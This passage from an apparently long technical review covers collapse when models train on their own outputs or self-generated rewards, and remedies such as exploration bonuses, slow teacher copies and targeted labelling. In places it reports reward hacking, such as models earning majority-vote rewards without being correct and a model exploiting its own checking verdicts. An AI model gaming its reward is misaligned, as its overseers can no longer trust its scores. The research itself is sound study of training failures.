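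If half the questions lean towards + and half lean equally towards −, the pushes in the second term cancel. Suppose chance then moves all of them slightly towards +. The model becomes more confident on the questions that already leaned towards +, which at moderate confidence strengthens their push. It becomes less confident on the questions that leaned towards −, and their push weakens. The pushes no longer cancel, so the shared parameter moves further towards + and the imbalance grows.

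This growth continues only while the probability of + on a typical question lies between about 21% and 79%. Outside that range, a more decided question pushes less, and the imbalance shrinks. Whether training collapses therefore depends on a race. If the questions become confident in their own answers soon enough, the shared movement dies out. If there are many questions, each sharpens slowly, and the shared movement has time to flip those that leaned the other way. The critical number of questions is approximately

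$$N_c \simeq \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2\,\ln\!\big[F^*/F(a)\big]}.$$

Here $\delta$ is the size of the initial imbalance, $a$ is the size of the starting logits, and $F^* \approx 0.096$ is the largest value of $F$. Above this number, the model gives the same answer to every question and its majority-vote reward approaches 1.

In Ding's simulations, the numerator was about 2.6 across a range of conditions. If $\lambda$ is 0.1 and the model initially gives its preferred answer 60% of the time, $F(a)$ is 0.048 and the threshold is about 370 questions. If $\lambda$ is 0.2 instead, the threshold drops to about 90. If $\lambda$ stays at 0.1 but the model starts at 75%, the threshold rises to about 10,000, and above 79% this simple model never collapses. These values of $\lambda$ are only illustrations, since nobody has measured such a value for a large language model.

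The theory explains a puzzling result from He and colleagues, whose training stayed stable with 128 problems or fewer but collapsed with 512 or more. It also fits the earlier collapse on hard data, where models start out less certain.

Ding tested the mechanism more directly in a small Transformer, the type of network that most language models use. Removing the shared direction prevented collapse entirely, and restoring it brought collapse back, which is good evidence that shared weights can cause the failure. The theory was much less successful at predicting collapse. Forecasts based on the network's initial kernel could rank runs by risk, but they underestimated how often runs would collapse and were right no more often than a forecast of collapse every time. One reason is that the kernel changes during training. At first, sharpening the model's answer to one question also helps it settle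 on separate answers to other questions, which protects against collapse, but this protection fades as training continues.

### Gains that sharpening does not predict

Some results suggest that internal rewards can do more than amplify existing preferences. If training only made a model certain of its original majority answers, its accuracy could not exceed that of the majority vote before training. He and colleagues tested this limit by training two models on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 without the answers.

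| Model | Majority of 1,024 samples, before training | Average single attempt, after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.3% | 48.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 50.8% | 68.1% |

Both models ended well above the limit, so some majority answers must have changed from wrong to right. He et al. take this as evidence that the models could solve more problems than before. This result is hard to reconcile with their general conclusion that internal rewards only amplify what a model already prefers.

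Influence between questions could explain both findings. In another experiment, Qwen3-1.7B-Base was trained separately on six problems for which the sample with the highest reward was usually wrong. Two problems outside the training set went from wrong to right. A model might learn to finish its calculations or state its answer more clearly, even when it is trained on a wrong answer. But the model had also corrected those two problems when it trained on them directly, so they may simply have been easy to correct. The AIME result is stronger evidence, although a gain of 17 points on 30 problems amounts to about five problems.

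Researchers still disagree about how to interpret such gains. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) argues that majority-vote rewards track verified ones, and says researchers have not settled when training without labels works. It also notes that some reported gains may come from test problems the model had already seen, or from rewards unrelated to correctness.

### From votes to verdicts on pictures

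None of these experiments involves images, and He and colleagues explicitly exclude general self-rewarding methods like that of Yuan and colleagues, in which a model grades its own answers. A model that rereads its output may notice a mistake it often makes, which a majority vote can't do because it only counts how often each answer appears.

He and colleagues provide some evidence that this matters. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on Countdown, a puzzle where the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Each model checked its own solutions against written instructions, and its verdict served as the reward. Around step 200, the verdicts became less accurate as the model learned to exploit its own checking. They then recovered, and the true success rate kept rising. Both models did better with this reward than with one based on confidence.

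The researchers class this as an external reward because arithmetic has definite rules. But the model being trained gave the verdicts, so this is internal supervision in the ordinary sense, and it did not lead to collapse. The result depended on how well the model judged. The 1.7B base model succeeded with only one of two sets of checking instructions, while a version trained to follow instructions succeeded with both.

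For a unified model, the equivalent of answering "1" every time is producing a picture that the judge approves whatever the prompt. A judge as lenient as Show-o's, which accepted about 99% of its own pictures, might allow this. Scoring a picture by how well the model can recover the prompt from it makes this harder, because no single picture can make every prompt probable. Neither scoring method removes consistent mistakes, such as confusing left and right. Han and colleagues' basic loop is less prone to runaway amplification than reinforcement learning, because the model finishes judging before training begins.

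### Collapse with a code grader

Training can also collapse when the reward doesn't come from the model's own judgement. In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, Lin (2026) trained Qwen-2.5-7B on competitive programming tasks, using an outside program to grade each solution as a pass or a fail. The share of tasks the model solved at the first attempt rose from 25% to 81% in the first 50 steps, then fell to nearly zero by step 200.

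That curve comes from a single run. Lin found the same pattern on a smaller scale in repeated runs of Qwen-2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion weights, trained in a chain of ten 20-step stages. Performance typically peaked within a stage and dropped before it ended. One run with Gemma-3-4B peaked at 32.8% and ended at zero.

Lin attributes the fall to over-optimisation. Early training strengthens useful habits the model already has, while further training narrows it to a few brittle patterns and overwrites its broader knowledge of programming. The tasks stayed the same throughout, so a switch to new tasks did not cause the fall. Penalties for changing the weights too much did not prevent it. Most of the runs used REINFORCE, a basic form of reinforcement learning. With GRPO, the model kept more of its progress from one stage to the next, but it still lost about 17 percentage points between the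 peak and the end of each stage.

This collapse differs from the one in majority-vote training, where the reward rose while accuracy fell because the model had learned to earn the reward without being right. In this case, the model got worse at what it was rewarded for. Reward hacking would not normally cause that, and an unstable training method seems more likely.

A fall in performance is weak evidence against self-judgement unless the researchers also train a model on correct rewards with the same settings. Shafayat and colleagues did this on DAPO, and only the self-trained model collapsed, so the source of the reward mattered in their case. Lin did not repeat the programming experiment with the model as its own judge.

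## The case that losing outside data is what causes collapse

Model collapse can happen even when nothing scores the outputs. If each model in a series learns only from what the previous one produced, small errors build up and rare material disappears. Some researchers therefore blame the decline on the loss of outside data, meaning data that doesn't come from the models in the series. On this view, a model can train on its own outputs as long as it also keeps the original data or something outside the model checks what it produces.

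### Early experiments on images and text

In *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) trained series of image generators from scratch. One series used StyleGAN2, a network that generates faces, and began with 70,000 photographs. Each later model trained only on faces generated by the one before. A faint cross-hatched pattern in the early images grew stronger every round, while realism and variety both fell. Another series used a diffusion model, which makes an image by removing noise step by step, to draw handwritten digits. The digits were illegible by the tenth round.

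Developers often make a generator favour its more typical outputs because these look better. When Alemohammad and colleagues did this, quality was maintained but variety fell faster. The generated digits stayed readable, but the images of each digit converged towards a single version. Self-training has a similar bias, since it keeps the pictures that a model rates highest.

The researchers also tested two ways of keeping real data. Adding the original photographs to every training set slowed the decline. Adding fresh real data each round could stop the decline, and performance then settled at a level that didn't depend on how good the first model was. In simulations, a modest amount of synthetic data helped, but the more the sampling favoured typical outputs, the less synthetic data could be used before performance suffered.

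Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, ran a similar test on OPT-125m, a small language model. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia text, then had it continue every 64-token block of that text with 64 tokens of its own. They fine-tuned the next model on the resulting artificial dataset, which was the same size as the original. They measured perplexity on real text, which is lower when a model predicts the text better. Fine-tuning on real text had lowered perplexity from 115 to 34. Over nine rounds of artificial text, it rose by 20 to 28 points, so the models still predicted real text much better than OPT-125m had before any fine-tuning.

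When each round also included a random tenth of the original text, performance fell only slightly. That run used ten passes over the data instead of five, so the original text may not explain the whole difference.

Shumailov and colleagues trace the decline to limited samples, models that cannot represent the data exactly, and imperfect training. Limited samples alone are enough to cause collapse. A word with a frequency of one in a thousand has about a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of 1,000 words. If the next model fits that sample exactly, it gives the word a probability of zero, and no later model in the series can recover it.

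### Refitting a bell curve a hundred times

The simplest case is a normal distribution, or Gaussian, which has only a mean and a variance. In each round, a researcher draws $n$ numbers from the current distribution and fits a new one to them. The maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance is

$$\hat\sigma^2_{k+1} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\bar x)^2, \qquad \mathbb{E}\big[\hat\sigma^2_{k+1}\mid \hat\sigma^2_k\big] = \frac{n-1}{n}\,\hat\sigma^2_k .$$

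The variance estimate is slightly too small on average because it uses distances from the sample's own mean $\bar x$, which lies closer to the sample than the true mean does. With 100 numbers per round, the expected variance falls by 1% each round, so about 37% of it ($0.99^{100}$) remains after 100 rounds.

Dividing by $n-1$ instead of $n$ removes this bias but doesn't prevent collapse. Alemohammad and colleagues and Shumailov and colleagues both prove that the variance still goes to zero. Each round multiplies it by a random factor that averages one, but a rise of 10% followed by a fall of 10% leaves 99%. The typical run therefore shrinks, while a few runs in which the variance grows keep the average up. For 100 rounds of 100 numbers, the approximate results are:

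| Estimate of the variance | Average variance left | Variance left in the median run |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 37% | 13% |
| Unbiased | 100% | 36% |

The mean also drifts, because each sample's mean differs a little from that of the distribution it was drawn from. With maximum likelihood fitting, it typically ends about 0.8 of the original standard deviation from where it began. The final distribution is narrower than the original and centred in the wrong place.

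Collapse takes a long time when samples are large. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) estimates that it takes roughly $n$ rounds with $n$ samples per round, so a million samples per round would delay collapse for about a million rounds. The time to forget a rare word is also roughly proportional to how often it appeared in the original text.

Sampling error in two parameters therefore can't explain why faces visibly deteriorated within a few rounds. A neural network estimates millions of weights from its data, and it adds errors of its own, such as the cross-hatching.

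### Adding synthetic data instead of replacing real data

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) point out that most of these experiments discard the old data in every round. They tested keeping it instead, and explained the results using linear regression, where the calculation is exact.

A model with $d$ weights learns from $T$ real data points whose labels contain noise of variance $\sigma^2$. Its predictions, with fresh noise added, become the labels for the next round. If the synthetic data replace the old data, the error after $n$ rounds, measured against the true relationship, is

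$$E_{\text{replace}} = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\times n .$$

The researchers took this result from earlier work and proved the corresponding one for data that accumulate:

$$E_{\text{accumulate}} = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\times\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2} \;\le\; \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\times\frac{\pi^2}{6}.$$

Under replacement, each round adds the same amount of squared error to the total. Under accumulation, the batch from round $i$ is only $1/i$ of the data at that point, so its noise moves the weights by $1/i$ as much and adds $1/i^2$ as much squared error. The total therefore never exceeds about 1.64 times the error from one round of replacement.

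Accumulation also gives later models more data. To separate the two effects, the researchers considered a series in which each model trains on an equally large dataset that comes entirely from the previous model. Its error grows roughly with the logarithm of $n$. As multiples of the first model's error, the results are:

| Round | Replace | Replace with a growing synthetic set | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
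| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 |

More synthetic data slows the growth in error, but the error has a limit only if you keep the original data. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) extends this limit beyond linear regression.

Even so, the accumulating series ends up with about 64% more error than its first model, which trained only on real data. *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024) distinguishes mitigating decline, where quality levels off below the first model's, from preventing it. In the regression example, accumulation only mitigates the decline, so a developer would do better to stop after the first round.

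Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained language models from scratch on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. For a GPT-2 model with nine million weights, the loss on held-out stories was 1.82 in the first round. By the fourth round, it had fallen to 1.74 with accumulation but risen to 2.39 with replacement. When the synthetic set used for replacement grew to match the size of the accumulated set, the loss rose to 2.18. When the models sampled more conservatively, the fourth-round loss was 5.82 with replacement and 1.75 with accumulation.

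The slight improvement under accumulation could be because later models trained on more text and so took more training steps. The synthetic stories probably didn't teach them anything new about the original ones. The "real" stories were also synthetic, written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They mattered because they came from outside the series of models, even though no person had written them.

Accumulation worked less well for variational autoencoders, a type of image generator that learns to compress and reconstruct pictures. On a set of celebrity faces, error kept rising, though much more slowly than with replacement. The generated faces still varied in major features such as gender, but glasses and accessories disappeared.

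### How realistic accumulation is

Gerstgrasser and colleagues consider accumulation the more realistic assumption, because new text on the internet doesn't replace the old. Developers also train on more data over time. Meta used 1.4 trillion tokens for its first Llama model, 2 trillion for the second and 15 trillion for the third.

Critics reply that keeping real data isn't enough if a significant share of the total is still synthetic. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) reports that collapse generally persists in such mixtures, and that it is generally worse in larger models when the synthetic data differ significantly from the real data. Yet in Gerstgrasser and colleagues' regression, the error levels off even as the synthetic share approaches 100%.

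The two results are compatible because they use different comparisons. *Strong Model Collapse* compares a mixture of real and synthetic data with the same amount of purely real data, so any lasting disadvantage counts against synthetic data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues ask whether error keeps growing from one round to the next. Error that levels off at about 1.64 times its original value is a poor result in the first comparison but a good one in the second, because it has stopped growing.

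Researchers also disagree about how much real data a series needs. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) describes a recent theoretical result under which real data must make up a non-negligible share. But Schaeffer and colleagues note that an earlier condition of this kind was sufficient, not necessary. The regression formula assumes that each round adds the same amount of synthetic data. In an earlier image experiment, quality fell quickly even though data accumulated, apparently because each round added twice as much synthetic data as the whole set already contained.

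A developer who fine-tunes a model on its own outputs decides whether to include outside data, so it matters less how realistic either assumption is.

### What a selector has to get right

A developer who has no more real data can instead use a verifier to filter the synthetic data. *Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng et al., 2024) argues that this can prevent collapse. The verifier adds information that the generator lacks, so this still fits the view that models need outside information.

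How good the verifier has to be depends on how fast the model would deteriorate without it. Suppose that a share $p_k$ of a model's outputs are good in round $k$, and that the selector accepts a share $t$ of the good ones and $f$ of the bad ones. The next model learns from the accepted outputs but, because learning is imperfect, it spoils a share $\varepsilon$ of the good ones. Then

$$p_{k+1} = (1-\varepsilon)\,\frac{p_k t}{p_k t + (1-p_k) f}.$$

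If $f < (1-\varepsilon)t$, the share of good outputs settles at

$$p^* = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)t - f}{t-f},$$

and otherwise it falls to zero. If each round spoils a tenth of the good outputs and the selector accepts 90% of them, the long-run results are:

| Bad outputs accepted | Good outputs in the long run |
|---|---|
| 10% | 89% |
| 30% | 85% |
| 70% | 55% |
| 80% | 10% |
| 85% | 0% |

A mediocre selector can therefore hold off the decline, because its small advantage applies in every round. But near a threshold, a small change in the selector has a large effect. If the selector accepts 85% of bad outputs instead of 70%, the model goes from being right about half the time to losing all its good outputs.

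A fixed program that checks answers stays on the same side of this threshold as long as the kinds of mistake stay the same, but a model that judges its own outputs may cross it, because training changes the judge. An average acceptance rate can also hide a kind of mistake that the judge never detects.

### Preferences that build up

A selector also decides which good outputs are kept for training. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach et al., 2024) shows that when people pick which outputs to train on, repeated retraining optimises for those people's preferences. This is useful if they prefer better pictures, but even a mild preference for one style can eventually eliminate the others. Suppose people keep 55% of the pictures in one style and 45% of those in another. If the two styles start out equally common and each model reproduces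 the mix of styles people kept, the favoured style makes up about 98% of the output after 20 rounds.

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) reports an experiment on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. Aeroplanes were the preferred class, and the model generated more of them as retraining went on. The researchers also simulated attackers who tampered with the selection. Mixing in real pictures moved the output closer to the real distribution, but a limited amount did not protect the model. A small supply of outside data therefore may not make up for a bad selector.

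Both studies treat people's preferences as fixed. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) studies what happens when those preferences change in response to the model's outputs. The main risks are then that preferences drift and that variety collapses. Real data can stabilise the process, but it matters which data is used and how much.

### Rounds of training with images and text

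Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2025), in *Multi-modal Synthetic Data Training and Model Collapse*, come closest to testing collapse in both directions between images and text. Starting from 1,000 captioned photographs, they trained two separate models for ten rounds. Stable Diffusion generates images from captions, and BLIP-2 writes captions for images.

In the basic version, each model trained alone on its own outputs. In another, a frozen model of the other type relabelled those outputs, so BLIP-2 wrote a new caption for each Stable Diffusion picture, or Stable Diffusion generated a new picture for each BLIP-2 caption. In a joint version, both models kept training. The researchers scored pictures with FID, which is lower when generated images are more like real ones, and captions with BLEU-4, which counts four-word sequences shared with human captions.

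| Training data | FID | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own latest outputs | 253.2 | 0.017 |
| Outputs of the original model in every round | 242.1 | 0.039 |
| Own outputs, relabelled by a frozen model | 223.1 | 0.032 |
| Own outputs, plus those of a different frozen model | 194.2 | 0.071 |
| Joint training of both models | 312.5 | 0.009 |

Joint training gave the worst results for both pictures and captions. Hu and colleagues call this "co-degradation" and attribute it to the models reinforcing each other's errors without a stable reference point. This differs from Han and colleagues' use of the word, because Hu's two models share no weights and each got worse through the data it received from the other.

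The results support keeping something fixed, but they don't isolate the effect of repeated rounds very well. Training only on the original Stable Diffusion's pictures gave almost as poor an FID as training on each round's new ones, so repeated fine-tuning on a small synthetic set may have caused much of the damage to the pictures. Using new outputs each round made a bigger difference for captions. The researchers give no measure of variation for the joint run, and the improvement in captions from relabelling is within the variation they do report.

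The pictures became less varied and lost background detail, but a CLIP model rated them as better matches for their captions because the captions didn't mention the lost details. A model that judges its own pictures only on whether they match their prompts could therefore report an improvement while its generation was collapsing. Collapse does not always reduce variety, however. BLIP-2's captions became more varied and used a wider vocabulary, but their grammar deteriorated.

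Sampling error also doesn't explain one of the changes in Stable Diffusion. Its images became more saturated, and for most of the ten occupations tested it generated women more often, even though the training captions didn't mention gender. When the researchers reduced the saturation after each round, the shift towards women mostly reversed. Random error wouldn't consistently favour one direction, so the training process must have pushed the model that way.

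### Charts checked by running a program

In *Recursive Self-Improvement in Unified Multimodal Models*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested outside checks on BAGEL, the unified model that Fang and colleagues trained on its own pictures. In each round, BAGEL drew charts from written requests, looked for errors in them, and wrote plotting programs for new examples of the kinds of chart it had got wrong. Ordinary software ran each program, and a checker compared the resulting chart with its specification. Only charts that passed became targets for training the generator.

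The check rejected many programs at first. About 70% ran, but only 34% produced the right chart. After four rounds, BAGEL's score on the easier of two test levels had risen from 45.7% to 60.2%. More training on its original data for the same number of steps left the score at 46.3%. An outside judge, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, found the same trend.

The researchers also ran one round in which BAGEL drew two charts for each of 15,320 requests and trained on the one it rated higher. Its score rose by 0.5 points on the easier level and 1.2 on the harder one, compared with 8.6 and 4.2 when it trained on verified charts made for the same requests.

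This comparison favours outside checks, but the judge wasn't the only difference. Plotting software drew the verified charts, while BAGEL drew the ones it selected itself. If both of BAGEL's charts had the wrong values, even a perfect judge could only have picked the less wrong one. Wang and colleagues make a similar point, that finding an error doesn't provide a correct example. A fairer test of BAGEL's judgement would have an outside judge choose from the same pairs.

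The experiment shows that a model can train for several rounds on data it helped to make without collapsing. Each round used newly built charts, so keeping the original data does not fully explain the result. BAGEL's judgement also changed between rounds, but it affected only which kinds of chart to practise, so a mistake could waste training without creating a wrong target. Replacing the updated judge with the original one lowered the final score by just 0.2 points on the easier level and one point on the harder level.

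### How far the comparison with co-degradation goes

Han and colleagues' basic loop resembles replacement, since the model fine-tunes on its own pictures with no real ones mixed in. But the prompts come from outside, and the model draws its pictures only once, before training starts, so errors have little chance to build up over rounds, though the extended version adds a second set of pictures.

The two failures also begin differently. If a model trains on unfiltered samples of its own output, the average push on its weights is initially zero:

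$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(x\mid y)\big] = \sum_x \nabla_\theta\,\pi_\theta(x\mid y) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0 .$$

The model's probabilities always add up to one, so training on its own unfiltered samples produces no change on average. The model shifts only because a finite sample differs by chance from the full distribution, and a larger sample reduces that difference. When a judge keeps some outputs and rejects others, the changes no longer cancel out on average. If the judge consistently approves the same mistake, training pushes the model towards that mistake, and drawing more pictures makes the push more reliable. The labels in the Janus-Pro-1B experiment were an extreme case, since they all pointed to the same empty picture.

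Most research on model collapse also can't show that generation and understanding decline together. The face generators of Alemohammad and colleagues don't answer questions about images, and Hu and colleagues measured image generation and captioning in separate models. Keeping outside data may protect both abilities in a unified model, but these experiments are mainly evidence about generation.

The measures used for unified models could miss this kind of collapse. GenEval and T2I-CompBench++ check whether each picture matches its prompt. A model that drew the same red book and blue cup every time could score perfectly, and its own judge should accept every picture, since each one matches the prompt. Detecting the loss of variety would require drawing many pictures for each prompt before and after self-training and comparing how much they vary.

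## Ways to keep self-training from collapsing

Self-training collapses when a model's mistakes become its labels or rewards. Developers can weaken this feedback using only the model, or bring in outside information that the model's mistakes do not affect. Internal remedies take fewer resources, but most only delay collapse or keep the model from favoring one answer, and they rarely provide information about which answer is right.

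### Keeping the model close to where it started

The simplest remedy is to penalize the model for moving away from its starting point. He and colleagues added a light penalty of this kind to majority-vote training, but it barely delayed collapse and made progress more erratic. It also did little for most confidence rewards. They argue that such penalties suit a fixed reward, whereas a reward the model produces itself changes as the model changes.

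Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, describe another weakness. GRPO divides the vote reward by its spread within the group but leaves the penalty undivided. With eight samples, the resulting gap between rewarded and unrewarded answers is 2 points when the group splits evenly and about 3 when seven agree. The reward therefore grows relative to the penalty just as the model is settling on one answer. A stronger penalty could offset this but would also hold back useful changes.

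Training on very few problems is another way to limit how far a model moves from its starting point, and it prevented collapse in He and colleagues' experiments. After 600 steps, a model trained on 512 problems had moved about twice as far as one trained on 32. Majority-vote training on the 40 problems of a 2023 mathematics competition also stayed stable, and it improved results on a different competition too. Small sets are therefore a safe way to adapt a model to a particular test, but they don't let it learn from thousands of unlabelled problems.

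### Keeping several answers in play

Exploration means any term in training that keeps a model's probability spread over several answers. Developers usually set its strength by trial and error, so Hwang and Hwang worked out how strong it has to be. They consider one question with $n$ possible answers, where the model gives answer $i$ with probability $p_i$. The reward for an answer is $p_i$ itself, the chance that another sample agrees. An exploration term of strength $c$ pulls every probability towards $1/n$. The logits then change at the rate

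$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = p_i\,(p_i - S_2) + c\left(\frac{1}{n} - p_i\right), \qquad S_2=\sum_j p_j^2 .$$

The left-hand term strengthens answers that are already common, and the right-hand term weakens them. For $n \geq 3$ answers, Hwang and Hwang prove that the outcome changes at $c = 1/n$ and again at $c = n/(4(n-1))$. With ten answers, these boundaries are 0.1 and about 0.278.

| Exploration strength | Where training ends | Example with ten answers |
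|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | One answer dominates, almost always the one that led at the start | At 0.05, the leader ends at 95% |
| Between 0.1 and 0.278 | The starting point decides | At 0.2, a leader that starts above 24% ends at 76%, and one that starts lower falls to 10% |
| Above 0.278 | All answers become equally likely | Every answer ends at 10% |

The example for the middle range assumes that the other nine answers start out equally likely.

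A more general theorem covers any exploration term that pulls each probability towards a weighted average of all of them. The weights $D_{ij}$ must be symmetric and non-negative, add up to one for each answer, and connect all the answers directly or indirectly. If $c$ is positive, training always climbs the function

$$F_c(p) = \frac{1}{3}\sum_i p_i^3 - \frac{1}{4}\Big(\sum_i p_i^2\Big)^2 - \frac{c}{4}\sum_{i,j} D_{ij}(p_i-p_j)^2$$

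and settles at a single equilibrium. (Hwang and Hwang print 1/2 in place of $c/4$, but only $c/4$ matches their training equation.) The learning rate affects how fast the model gets there but not which equilibria exist. The proof assumes exact gradients, very small steps and a single question that shares no weights with others.

In this simple model, pulling towards equal probabilities prevents collapse only by making the model answer at random. A bonus for rare answers is more useful. If $N$ of $G$ samples give an answer, each of them earns an extra $-c_b\log(N/G)$. Suppose seven of eight samples agree. Each of the seven earns $1 + c_b\log(8/7)$ and the odd one out earns $c_b\log 8$, so the odd one out does better when

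$$c_b > \frac{1}{\log 7} \approx 0.51 .$$

This holds if developers add the bonus before GRPO divides by the spread. If they add it afterwards, it has to be two to three times as large.

Hwang and Hwang tested this on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with 128 mathematics problems, chosen so that the model's most common answer was initially wrong on half of them. After 200 steps of ordinary majority-vote training, the model had collapsed onto one answer on 66% to 79% of the problems they counted. Adding a bonus of 0.6 before the division cut that share to 2% or less in all six runs, but adding it after the division made no real difference.

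The bonus prevented collapse, but it made the model's single attempts less accurate than training without it. A single attempt was right 36.5% of the time with the bonus and 48.1% without it, compared with 35.4% before training. At least one of 32 attempts was right on 71% of problems with the bonus and 56% without it. When a separate model chose the best of 32 attempts, its choice was right 56.9% of the time with the bonus and 52.6% without it, but 60.3% of the time when the attempts came from the model before training.

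An exploration term that treats all answers alike cannot change how a model ranks them when it trains on each question separately. A model that prefers a wrong answer will still prefer it, only less strongly. The right answer still appears among the samples, but something other than the exploration term has to identify it.

### Labels from a slower copy or a reworded question

*Co-rewarding* keeps majority voting but takes the votes from somewhere other than the answers that earn the reward. In one version, a slowly changing copy of the model, called the teacher, answers each question eight times. The model in training earns a reward for matching the teacher's most common answer. After each step, the teacher's weights $\tilde\theta$ move slightly towards the current model's weights $\theta$:

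$$\tilde\theta \leftarrow \alpha\,\tilde\theta + (1-\alpha)\,\theta .$$

The share of its old weights that the teacher keeps at each step, $\alpha$, rises from 0.99 to 0.9999 during training. At 0.99, the teacher takes about 69 steps to replace half of its old weights, and at 0.9999 it takes about 6,900. If the model suddenly starts answering "1" to everything, the teacher still answers as it did before, so the model gets no reward for the new habit. The method needs no outside information, only the computation for a second set of answers.

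The other version uses a larger model, Qwen3-32B, to reword every question in advance. The model being trained answers both wordings, and the vote on each wording provides the label for the other. The larger model supplies no answers, but the method depends on it to preserve the meaning of each question.

The researchers compared both versions, and a combination of the two, with ordinary voting and with true labels. For Qwen3-4B-Base trained on about 14,000 problems from DAPO, the percentages of correct answers were:

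| Source of labels | MATH500 | GSM8K | AMC | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 71.2 | 26.2 | 21.1 | 4.6 |
| Ordinary vote | 73.4 | 64.1 | 40.8 | 9.2 |
| Vote on the other wording | 73.8 | 75.9 | 43.8 | 10.6 |
| Slow copy | 77.8 | 91.9 | 48.5 | 14.3 |
| Slow copy and other wording | 79.2 | 90.5 | 49.0 | 15.1 |
| True answers | 83.6 | 85.1 | 52.9 | 20.6 |

The slow copy beat ordinary voting on all four tests and did not collapse on any of the training sets. It also beat training with the true labels on GSM8K, but this may have more to do with answer format than mathematics, since the untrained model scored 26% on these school problems and 71% on the harder MATH500. Training with the true labels was clearly better on MATH500 and the two competition sets.

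Rewording was less reliable, preventing collapse on the MATH problems but not on DAPO. The researchers suggest this is because MATH questions are easier to reword in varied ways. Another likely reason is that if a model answers "0" to every question, its answers will match however the question is worded.

The benefit of swapping labels between wordings is also uncertain. After training on both wordings of the MATH problems, Qwen3-8B-Base scored 81.2% on MATH500 with swapped labels and 80.2% with ordinary votes. On AIME, it scored slightly higher without the swap. Much of the benefit for this model may therefore have come from training on more versions of each question.

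There is better evidence that the teacher should keep changing. When the researchers froze it, the accuracy of its labels hardly improved, and Qwen3-8B-Base trained on DAPO scored 78.0% on MATH500, compared with 80.6% when the teacher was updated. But an updated teacher can also pick up the model's mistakes, so slow updates may only delay the feedback. The published curves cover roughly 300 steps, which was long enough for ordinary voting to collapse in the same experiments but not long enough to show that a slowly updated teacher would remain stable indefinitely.

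### Tasks that are easier to check than to solve

A model can also give itself a better reward if the task has rules it can check its answers against. The Countdown puzzles used by He and colleagues are an example. Four different numbers can be combined in 7,680 ways by varying the order, operations and brackets, though many of these are equivalent, but checking a proposed solution takes only three calculations.

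The researchers trained the model on 4,000 puzzles and tested it on 1,000 others. The model checked that its own solution used each number exactly once, contained only arithmetic and reached the target. The training used no supplied answers, but someone had to choose a task with clear rules and write the rules down.

The 1.7B base model learned only when those rules told it not to look for its own solution and to reject invalid expressions immediately; a short checklist was not enough. The version already trained to follow instructions started above 60% accuracy, higher than the base model ever reached, and finished above 80%.

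This remedy still depended on imperfect verdicts. Their accuracy settled above 50%, but random guessing would get half of yes/no judgements right. Arithmetic also gives the model a procedure to follow, whereas judging a picture depends more on perception, and written rules cannot help a model that mistakes left for right.

### Buying labels where wrong votes do most harm

If developers can get true answers to only some questions, they have to choose which questions. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, first tested how much wrong labels contribute to collapse. They trained three Qwen3 models on majority votes, with and without the questions on which the vote was wrong. Performance rose and then fell quickly when they used all the votes, but stayed stable when they masked the wrong ones.

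This is good evidence that wrong votes drive the collapse, although masking also reduces the training data, which may have helped. Masking is not a remedy in itself, because identifying the wrong votes requires the true answers.

Wrong votes are not all equally harmful. Wang and colleagues measure the harm with the corrective advantage gap (CAG), the distance between the advantages that GRPO would compute from the true answer and from the vote:

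$$\text{CAG} = \lVert A - \tilde A\rVert_2 .$$

$A$ lists the advantages of all the samples when they are scored against the true answer, and $\tilde A$ lists their advantages when they are scored against the answer chosen by vote. If five of eight samples give the same wrong answer, the gap between $A$ and $\tilde A$ depends on the other three answers.

| The other three samples | CAG |
|---|---|
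| All three are right | 5.66 |
| One is right, two give other wrong answers | 4.88 |
| None is right | 2.83 |

The gap is zero when the vote is correct. It is largest when the vote is wrong and all three outvoted samples are right, because the vote then rewards every wrong sample and penalises every right one. If none of the three is right, there is no correct sample to reward, so using the true answer only stops the model from learning the mistake.

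The researchers also connect the gap to the direction of training. In the simplest case, where the samples affect the weights equally strongly and in unrelated directions, the cosine of the angle between the true update and the voted one is $1 - \text{CAG}^2/(2G)$. This is −0.49 for the middle row and −1 for the top row, where the vote pushes the weights in the opposite direction to the true update. In general, they can only prove an upper limit on the cosine, and this limit is weak when the samples' effects are very unequal. If the strongest effect is 100 times the weakest, as their theorem measures it, the limit for the middle row is 0.94, which rules out very little.

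CAG can't be computed without a question's label, so a method called CARE predicts it using two small networks. The first estimates whether each vote is right, using signals such as the lengths of the answers, how far they agree and the model's internal activity. The second predicts how many minority answers are right when the vote is wrong. CARE keeps the votes it rates most reliable, gets labels for the questions with the highest predicted CAG and drops the remaining questions. The new labels also train the two networks. In the best setting for the 4B model, CARE kept a quarter of the votes and got labels for a fifth of the questions.

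Wang and colleagues trained on the roughly 17,000 DAPO problems for two passes and averaged the results over six mathematics tests.

| Labels | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
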